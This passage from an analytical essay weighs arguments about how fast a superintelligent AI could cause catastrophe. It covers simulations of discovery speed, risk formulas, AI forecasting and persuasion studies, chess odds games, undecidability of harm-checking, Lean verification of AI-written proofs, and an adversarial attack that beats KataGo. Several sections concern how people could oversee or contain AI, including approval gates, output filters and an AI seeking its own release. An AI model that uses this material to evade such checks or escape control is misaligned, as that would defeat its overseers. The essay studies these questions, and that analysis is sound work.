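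In Luuk's formula, a system with no access has zero competence, however intelligent it is. That seems right, but the formula also limits how much intelligence can add. If knowledge and access are both at their maximum, raising intelligence from 0 to 1 only raises competence from 2 to 3. At lower levels of knowledge, the proportional gain is smaller. Luuk built the assumption that access matters more than intelligence into the formula, so the formula can't be evidence for it. He describes the formula as an accounting device, not a calibrated law.

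The formula also holds knowledge and access fixed, whereas a clever system might use its intelligence to get more of both. Luuk addresses this with a separate chain of conditions for a fast catastrophe, where "fast" means between minutes and a couple of weeks. The conditions are that a superintelligent system exists, that it already knows enough or can learn it quickly, that it quickly turns that knowledge into dangerous access, that the knowledge and access together are enough for a catastrophe, and that the system soon misuses them. He calls the chain sufficient but not necessary, since a catastrophe could also happen by accident or take longer.

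**The speed-up formula.** Luuk's main mathematical result concerns how much faster a more intelligent system could learn. An agent has a pool of hypotheses to test, of which a fraction p would prove useful. With probability s, it picks the best one available. Otherwise it picks at random, and succeeds with probability p. Luuk treats s as the agent's intelligence. Its chance of a useful pick is therefore s + (1 − s)p, and an agent with intelligence s₁ makes discoveries faster than one with intelligence s₂ by a factor of

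M = [s₁ + (1 − s₁)p] / [s₂ + (1 − s₂)p].

M is 1 when every hypothesis is useful (p = 1), because even random choice always works. It approaches s₁/s₂ as useful hypotheses become rarer and p approaches 0. Luuk's "regular" agent has s = 0.1 and his superintelligent one has s = 0.9, so the superintelligent agent can be at most nine times as fast. An agent that always chose perfectly could be at most ten times as fast as the regular one.

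Luuk tested this with a program in which agents search through 100 yes-or-no hypotheses. The value of each depends on some of the others, and an agent can test some of them only after confirming earlier ones. Most scenarios also include useless hypotheses that waste a test. The agent's starting knowledge is the share of the 100 that it has already confirmed. A test takes 100 times as long in the physical scenarios as in the others. Two scenarios add ten approval gates, which multiply the test time by 20 in the digital case and by 5 in the physical one.

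Luuk ran each of the six scenarios 100 times at each of five levels of intelligence, for a total of 3,000 runs. The times below are how long an agent took on average, in the model's own units, to make all the useful discoveries it could.

| Scenario | Starting knowledge | Useless hypotheses per real one | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
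| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, no gates | 10% | 9 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with gates | 10% | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, no gates | 10% | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with gates | 10% | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The speed-up stayed below nine throughout. Against an agent that chose almost entirely at random, the superintelligent agent was up to 82 times as fast, well below the formula's limit of 1,000 for that pair.

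Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff. Intelligence hardly speeds anything up if the remaining problems are easy, as in "Connecting the dots". If they are hard, the speed-up is large, but mainly because the regular agent wastes so much time. Adding useless hypotheses raised the regular agent's time from 22 to 98, while the superintelligent agent's time barely changed. In the physical scenarios, even the agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time because each test was slow.

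The dilemma concerns how much intelligence helps, not whether anyone is safe. In "Connecting the dots", the regular agent finishes in 22 units without help from superintelligence. If a catastrophe required only that kind of work, D would be low.

Luuk also argues that approval gates hold back superintelligent agents disproportionately. In the digital scenario, gates made the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the regular agent only 1.6 times as long. But they added less time for the superintelligent agent (41 units) than for the regular one (56 units), and the superintelligent agent with gates was still faster than the regular agent without them. Gates are more useful if someone uses the delay to notice what is happening.

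An AI that only has to test things on computers can run many experiments at once, and each can be nearly instant. Luuk accepts that the argument from slow experiments mostly fails for digital tasks such as breaking into networks and manipulating financial systems. An AI that moved money or reconfigured servers at machine speed might finish before anyone could respond. He therefore recommends putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or approval by several people before a critical action. This exception is large because many of the dangerous abilities on Sotala's list, such as cyberwarfare and social manipulation, are wholly or partly digital.

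### Does the limit depend on how Luuk defines intelligence?

Intelligence in Luuk's simulation affects only which hypothesis an agent tests next. Every agent chooses from the same list and spends no time thinking, and a given test uses the same resources whichever agent runs it. All agents also end up with about the same discoveries, so a more intelligent agent can't find anything that a less intelligent one would never have found. These rules make the limit on the speed-up unavoidable, because an agent can get faster only by avoiding wasted tests, and it can't improve further once it wastes none.

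The number nine comes from the values that Luuk chose for s. If the regular agent had s = 0.01, the limit would be 90. Nobody has measured s for human scientists or shown that a single number could describe them.

We can also change the rules one at a time. Suppose ten discoveries are needed, and the regular agent takes 100 tests to make them. A perfect chooser needs ten tests, so it is ten times as fast, which is the limit under the original rules. If it also invents an instrument that halves the time for each test, it becomes nearly twenty times as fast, because building the instrument takes some time. If it instead designs experiments that each settle two questions, it needs five tests and is about twenty times as fast.

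Luuk anticipates both objections. He replies that a new instrument is itself a hypothesis that someone has to test. That is true, but it only has to be tested once. He concedes that later tests could then become much faster, and that his simulation does not capture this. He argues that richer experiments would reduce the number of tests only by a constant factor, and that the limit already covers this. I don't see how it does, since the limit assumes that each test settles one hypothesis.

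Copies of a system would also change the result. If there are ten candidates at each stage and ten copies test one each, a stage takes as long as a single test. The copies then do as well as one agent that always chooses correctly, though they are no cleverer than the regular agent. Luuk answers that copies can't shorten an experiment that has to run for a year, or skip a stage that depends on an earlier one. He is right, and this part of his argument holds under all these changes. His model gives a good reason to expect some physical inventions to arrive slowly, but the ninefold limit follows from his definition.

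### One more actor among three thousand

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, uses a model in which the height of intelligence hardly matters at all. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, argues that the danger lies in the weapons, laboratories and networks that a mind can operate, and that people can already operate them. He supposes that N people or machines are each able to end civilisation, and that each has the same probability P of doing so in any year. Civilisation's median lifespan, the time by which it has a 50 per cent chance of having ended, is then

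ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P)).

If 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median lifespan is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same chance shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

The small number depends on treating the superintelligence as one more biologist. Sotos also lets a more dangerous actor count as several ordinary ones. A superintelligence with 100 times the usual probability counts as biologists 3,001 to 3,100, which he describes as "hardly a newsworthy event", but by his formula it still shortens the median by about seven years.

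He also considers a superintelligence with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, which would make it as dangerous as 50,000 biologists. He argues that a world with 50,000 such people is more likely and closer than a murderous machine. But if we put his figure into the formula, the median lifespan falls from 231 years to about 13, because one superintelligence adds far more risk than all 3,000 biologists together.

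The model also requires the actors to be independent. An AI that helped other people make weapons would raise their probabilities as well as adding its own, and one that helped detect outbreaks would lower them. The model has no rule for counting copies. A thousand copies with the same aims might behave as a single actor with many more chances to succeed, or they might all fail for the same reason.

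Sotos's probabilities are guesses, and one of his examples suggests they may be too high. He counts about 180,000 people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, its median lifespan would be 3.8 years, and it would have had about a 14 per cent chance of surviving from 2015 to 2026. It's more likely that far fewer of these people could do it, or that they are much less inclined to try, than that we have been lucky.

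Sotos argues more convincingly that narrow software could be dangerous by increasing N, much like Bostrom's do-it-yourself biology tools. But it doesn't follow that superintelligence would add little risk. Sotos says that a superintelligence can add only the risk that people don't already pose, and imagines biologists with a 99 per cent chance of ending civilisation within 20 years. In his example of 3,000 biologists, the chance over 20 years is about 6 per cent, so a superintelligence could still add a great deal of risk.

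## Tests of how far machines can exceed people

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that machines have much room to outdo people at most tasks that matter. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) includes two testable predictions. They expect AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

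Machines passed the best people at chess long ago, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as an exception. The AGI Friday blog post *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that forecasting is the exception. Its author also expects little room for machines to exceed people at forecasting, but thinks AI will become "wildly superhuman at most things". So even a correct prediction about forecasting would be weak evidence about other tasks.

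These tests are better at showing that machines can exceed people than at showing that they can't. If a machine beats the best people at a task, the limit on performance must be above the human level. If it only matches them, people may be close to the limit, or the machine may still be improving.

### Forecasting

Forecasters give each event a probability. A common way to grade them is the Brier score, which is the average over all questions of

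(p − x)²

where p is the forecaster's probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat that by about 0.13. They are therefore about 0.12 away from a perfect score, which nobody could reach because some events are unpredictable. The headroom is whatever part of that 0.12 a better forecaster could remove.

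In mid-2025 AI was still well behind professional forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports four quarterly contests on Metaculus between a team of professionals and a team of the best bots. The bots lost all four, by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) still rated the professionals ahead, and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027.

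In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* claimed that AI had probably already caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them and ranked slightly above them on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it warned that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time.

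*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, the company that organises the superforecasters, adds that they had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Teams consistently outperform individuals, so this is a serious objection, especially as Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was partly about teams. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, since an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given.

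Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that no entrant on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price, after allowing for the number of entrants. This is a good reason to doubt that AI can improve on the market. It is weak evidence that people forecast better than AI, because the superforecasters' median forecast did not reliably beat the price either.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI took the top two places. This result is harder to dismiss than the previous one because people and machines were competing at the same time.

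One season's ranking depends partly on luck, and the cup was not a match against an expert team. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, had described recent tournaments as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Good Judgment has invited the leading AI developers to a direct contest, but its *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* reports that none had responded.

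*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. It is too early to call the forecasting prediction falsified, because nobody has shown that AI outperforms expert teams. But AI has gone from well behind good forecasters to about level with them in little more than a year.

Whether AI stops near the human level depends on how much of the remaining error is noise. Astral Codex Ten discusses a 2010 study, co-authored by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3 per cent on sport and 6 per cent on film takings. These small margins may mean that good methods soon reach the limit of what can be predicted, but the sports result may not apply to politics, where nobody works to keep contests even as sports leagues do. In the sports data, the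 markets beat a constant guess of 50 per cent by 0.04 Brier points, less than a third of the margin by which professional forecasters beat it on Metaculus.

The post then makes three guesses at the ceiling, using a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100:

- If AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it reaches 56.
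- If it improves on them by as much as Samotsvety, an exceptionally good team, improved on earlier superforecasters, it reaches 65.
- If it improves on them by as much as chess programs have improved on champions, it reaches 85.

Suppose a market gives a 50 per cent chance to something that will happen. On average, a machine at these three levels would give it 54, 56 or 62 per cent. These figures are rough, and the author acknowledges that AI helped with the arithmetic. Even this author, who sees about a 70 per cent chance of AI ending up far beyond the best people, doesn't expect it to have anything close to perfect foresight.

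AI may have a larger lead in speed than in accuracy. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that an AI can do a week of its author's research and analysis in half an hour. A government or company could use that speed to get expert-level forecasts on thousands of questions that nobody now has time to study.

A system making plans would need a different kind of forecast, about what would happen if it took one action instead of another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it. That test was about a year old when the post was written, but the experts consulted for the post still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at such questions. An AI that is good at predicting elections may therefore not be good at predicting the results of its own actions.

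### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three of their four experiments, each participant rated agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic instead. The table shows how much more each group of persuaders shifted opinion than the neutral chats did.

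| Human persuaders | Number | Shift beyond control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human participants had a fair chance to do well. The selected laypeople were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 competitors, and the debaters included four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI, see which of their past conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. In the main analysis, no individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's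 average.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and reply length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

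Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive a group was. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false.

The AI won because it could say much more in the same conversation, which Bostrom would call a speed advantage. At a human pace, it argued no better than a well-prepared champion, so someone who believes people are close to the ceiling on the quality of an argument can accept the whole result. Tailoring messages to each person seems to matter less. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that a large one found only small effects from personalisation, although another found that tailored messages were significantly more persuasive.

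The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

These experiments are only a weak test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, which concerned getting people to act against their own interests. Many donors would probably be happy to have given a few pence to a well-known charity. The experiments also didn't cover face-to-face conversation, persuaders whom people already trust, high stakes, or people who would never agree to take part. The researchers stopped the human persuaders from pasting in text, to keep out AI-written messages. That made the comparison cleaner, but people with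 prepared answers or AI help might have done better.

The effects also faded. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, which matters because many people now talk to AI every week.

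So AI has exceeded experts at changing opinions by text, and the prediction about self-interest is still open.

### Chess with a piece missing

A test score may not show how far ahead the winner is. Once a chess program wins nearly every game against people, its score can hardly rise, however much the program improves. Making the program start without one of its pieces makes the margin visible again, because the results show how much material its extra skill can make up for.

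Chess also limits how much intelligence can help. A player who starts a knight ahead and never makes a mistake will almost certainly win, however intelligent the opponent is. A program that starts without a knight can beat people only because they make mistakes.

At first, chess programs that started a game without one of their knights struggled against grandmasters. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, the grandmaster David Smerdon describes losing his first such game against the program Komodo, then winning the match convincingly. A later version, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters with the same handicap. The volunteer project Leela Chess Zero then trained a program specifically for these games. The project's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that this program beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws.

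The table shows results for Leela's handicap programs, with a draw counting as half a point.

| Piece the program gives up | Time per player | Human opponents | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Lenderman | 15 of 18 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 44.5 of 59 |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players, mostly below master level or young masters | 22 of 31 |
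| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster | 14 of 34 |

Both rook results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The Jerusalem games were long, and nobody won without at least 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by another program. Some people lost despite playing at over 90 per cent accuracy. Leela tended to keep the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something.

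The queen-for-knight match was part of an open challenge with a $300 prize, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Several grandmasters tried the challenge, and only Xiong finished ahead.

Extra time helped people a great deal. The top grandmasters who scored 25 per cent at rook odds in short games had an average rating of 2714. The project estimates that a player rated about 2400 would score 50 per cent at the same odds in games with 90 minutes per player. If that is right, the usual rating formula implies that those grandmasters would score about 86 per cent in the longer games.

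At knight odds in long games, the estimated break-even rating is about 2600, which is higher than most grandmasters' ratings. There is less evidence for this estimate. Joel Benjamin, rated 2473 according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), played an earlier version of the program at this handicap. According to a message in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), he led 4 to 3 with one game left, so he could no longer lose the match.

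The best chess programs still don't play perfectly. Spectator Australia describes a game between two of them, Stockfish and Leela. Stockfish rated White's position as essentially a certain win, but Leela had already found an option that changed the assessment.

People would begin any conflict with AI with far more resources, because they control the power stations, factories and armies. The chess results suggest that a large lead is not enough to protect people who make mistakes under time pressure, and that slowing things down could help them a lot. But a chess player can't bring in more pieces or switch off the opponent, as people might be able to do against an AI. Leela's handicap programs had also played over a million games online by December 2025, which is far more practice than a system trying to seize power would get.

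### Novices in a laboratory

AI already does better than experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory planning. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI also helps beginners do the physical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading mid-2025 AI models that lacked some of the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks similar to the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

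The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial's result is evidence against a very large benefit from AI, but it doesn't rule out a useful one. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

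People with AI also got further before they failed. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When growing cells, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, and those with AI finished about six days earlier on average.

The AI's advice was less useful on other tasks, partly because it often contained errors that a beginner couldn't spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. By the end of the study, people with AI became less confident that it was helping, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

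Ord's point about skills that are hard to put into words applies here, since a model may describe the right steps without giving a beginner the manual skill to carry them out. But the trial measured how much a model helps novices, and an expert who can recognise its mistakes might benefit more. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, because models, tools and people's skill at using them keep changing.

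### From a test score to a catastrophe

Even a clear win over experts doesn't show that a system has passed the danger threshold, D. For example, the experiments on persuasion measured an average change of opinion, but someone trying to steal a password needs only one employee to give in. If one employee in a thousand would give in, a system that writes to 10,000 of them should find about ten. But a lead of four points over a champion debater may not help it at all to persuade one particular guard who follows a strict rule.

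A catastrophe would also require combining many abilities over a long period. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan discusses radiologists, whose continued employment doesn't seem to depend on any identified ability at which they outperform AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. That is a good reason not to conclude from scores on separate tests that an AI could take over. The example is only weakly reassuring, though, because hospitals may keep radiologists for legal reasons or because patients trust them, and an AI that was breaking the rules would not need a hospital's approval.

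Low scores go out of date quickly. An AI won the Metaculus Cup little more than a year after the forecasting contests of mid-2025 had suggested that professionals would stay comfortably ahead. The biology trial is now older than those contests were when the AI won, so its results may be out of date too.

In all these tests, the systems were also following someone's instructions. A persuasion test can show that a model is good at arguing for a charity, but not whether it would ever argue for its own release. That depends on the model's aims, and some of the evidence about those aims comes from what systems have done outside tests.

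## Whether people can understand and check systems unlike themselves

If a system beats people at every test, they might still be able to correct it when it goes wrong. Whether they can depends on whether the system is "beyond human problem-solving" in the second sense, meaning that it is itself a problem people can't solve.

The theory of computation offers one reason for optimism. In the 1930s Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A "universal" version can imitate every other machine of this type, and most computer scientists think it can compute anything that is computable at all. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) quotes Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine". If he was right, a person could in principle carry out every step of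 any AI's program by hand, so no AI's workings would be inaccessible to us.

Gwern replies that this ignores time and memory. An ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might work through human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist. Even if one did, the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than the ant. People aren't much better off. A language model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 200 billion operations for each fragment of a word it produces. At one operation a second, a person would need more than 6,000 years to calculate a single fragment, and would finish with no idea why the model produced that one.

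So a computation that can be followed step by step may still take more than a lifetime to understand. But people rarely understand things by following every step. Engineers know that a bridge will hold without tracking its atoms, and groups can rely on work that no member has mastered. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, took tens of thousands of pages, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* no human had fully understood it. Safety depends on whether a system's behaviour has an explanation short enough for people to find and check. Such an explanation may exist despite Gwern's example of the ant, though Turing's argument doesn't guarantee it.

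### What no program can decide

People could also use machines to inspect machines. But Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no tool can determine in advance, for every AI, whether running it would cause harm.

Their proof relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Turing showed that no program can do this in every case. If one could, a programmer could use it as a test inside a second program, which would run the test on itself, then stop if the test predicts that it will run forever and run forever if the test predicts that it will stop. The test would be wrong about the second program whatever it answered. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable when no program can always finish with the right answer.

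The step from halting to harm is short:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm always reports correctly whether running a program R on an input D will hurt people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something that hurts people.
3. HaltHarm hurts people if T stops on I, and otherwise never gets that far.
4. So Harm could find out whether any T stops on any I, just by examining HaltHarm. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

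The theorem is correct, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single method can give the right answer for every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. One example that Alfonseca and colleagues give, the "busy beaver" problem, now counts against their argument. It asks, roughly, how much a program of a given size can do before it stops, and it is undecidable in general. In 2016 it was still unsolved for programs with five internal states because about forty cases remained. An online collaboration settled all of them in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

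An inspector can also block every program it can't prove safe, accepting that some of those programs will be harmless. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to tools that must block every harmful program and let every harmless one through. A tool that blocked everything would stop all harmful programs but be useless, so the practical question is how many useful systems would pass.

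Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. But they think existing methods could never verify a superintelligence, because it would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as its input. This is a practical judgement, not part of the theorem. It seems right for the AI itself, since nobody can yet define "hurts people" precisely enough to prove anything about it. It is less convincing for the equipment around the AI, because a small program that decides which messages may leave a building can be simple enough to verify even if the system sending them is not.

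HaltHarm also has no intelligence. The same theorem applies to every app on a phone, as Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge, and people run billions of such programs without a formal guarantee. The theorem therefore gives no special reason to fear intelligent machines. But it weakens the hope that limits on computation will keep people safe, because those limits also apply to an AI's overseers, and predicting what an AI will do may be one of the problems that no AI can solve.

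Real computers have finite memory, so in theory an inspector could list every state a machine might reach. But even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

### Checking an answer and finding one

The best reason to think people could supervise something more intelligent than themselves is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He said it took him three years of Sundays to find the two factors, but anyone who can multiply can check them in an afternoon. The same is often true of NP-hard problems such as planning a delivery route, so an overseer could let a machine search for years and check only what it found.

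People can check a system unlike themselves when a good answer comes with evidence they can verify, but most claims about safety don't. A single input that triggers a dangerous flaw shows that a program has one, while showing that it has none requires ruling out every input. Overseers could leave that work to the program's author, human or machine, by refusing to run the program without a proof that a simple checker can confirm. They would still have to state exactly what the proof should establish.

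Mathematics should be among the easiest subjects to check, because its statements are precise and a proof doesn't depend on how the world responds. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given its agents about 4,000 problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the papers are over 100 pages long, and few mathematicians could properly check one of those in three hours, so for human readers checking was slower than finding, the reverse of what is usual.

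People can rely on a proof without trusting its author if it is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. At release, 127 of the 372 solved problems, about a third, came with Lean proofs.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of publication because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. The withdrawn papers came from a cluster without Lean proofs, according to TheZvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits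 outside experts.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he thinks some of the proofs that Lean hasn't checked will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, because the number of failures affects how many of the published results are likely to be false. Suppose the model had written a plausible proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems it didn't solve, and reviewers wrongly accepted 1 per cent of them. That would add about 36 false results, a tenth of the published total.

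Human checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his own field. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, about the release, and it called at least one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination". Anyone who used a weaker AI to supervise a stronger one would often have to guess, as here, whether the weaker AI was right or had been unable to follow the proof.

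### What a machine-checked proof certifies

By late November, Infobae put the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42 per cent, up from a third. A different way of counting may explain some of the increase, but Lean proofs have certainly become much easier to produce. In September, agents run by Anthropic took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. By November, Anthropic said it could do it in 30 hours. A startup called Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups and reported finding 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers. Independent experts told Quanta Magazine they were satisfied with Axiom's work. If this continues, Lean may check the October manuscripts long before people have read them.

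A Lean proof shows that a formal statement is true, but not that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change, and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

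Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, the September proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and derives its bound differently. They say the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

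Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation from ordinary mathematical language is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. Like the theorem about harm, this rules out a method that always works, but it doesn't stop people from checking a particular translation.

The formal statement can also be weaker than the announcement. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. A group of physicists vetting the work later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critic's blog post, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. If the critic is right, people could have been misled about what the computer had checked, even though it made no mistake.

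When a question is precise, people can therefore check the work of a system more capable than they are without understanding it. Most of what they would want from a superintelligence is harder to state precisely. Nobody can write "this vaccine factory will not be misused" as a theorem in Lean, and a correct proof doesn't show what else the system that wrote it might do.

### A flaw that no strong human player would have

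We can't safely judge a machine by its best work, as people often judge other minds. If a person plays Go at championship level, we can safely assume they won't lose a large group of stones in plain view, but we can't assume the same of a machine that plays at that level.

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any person. In their 2022 paper *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played so badly otherwise that amateurs could beat it. The attacker let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then slowly surrounded KataGo's ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of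 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play.

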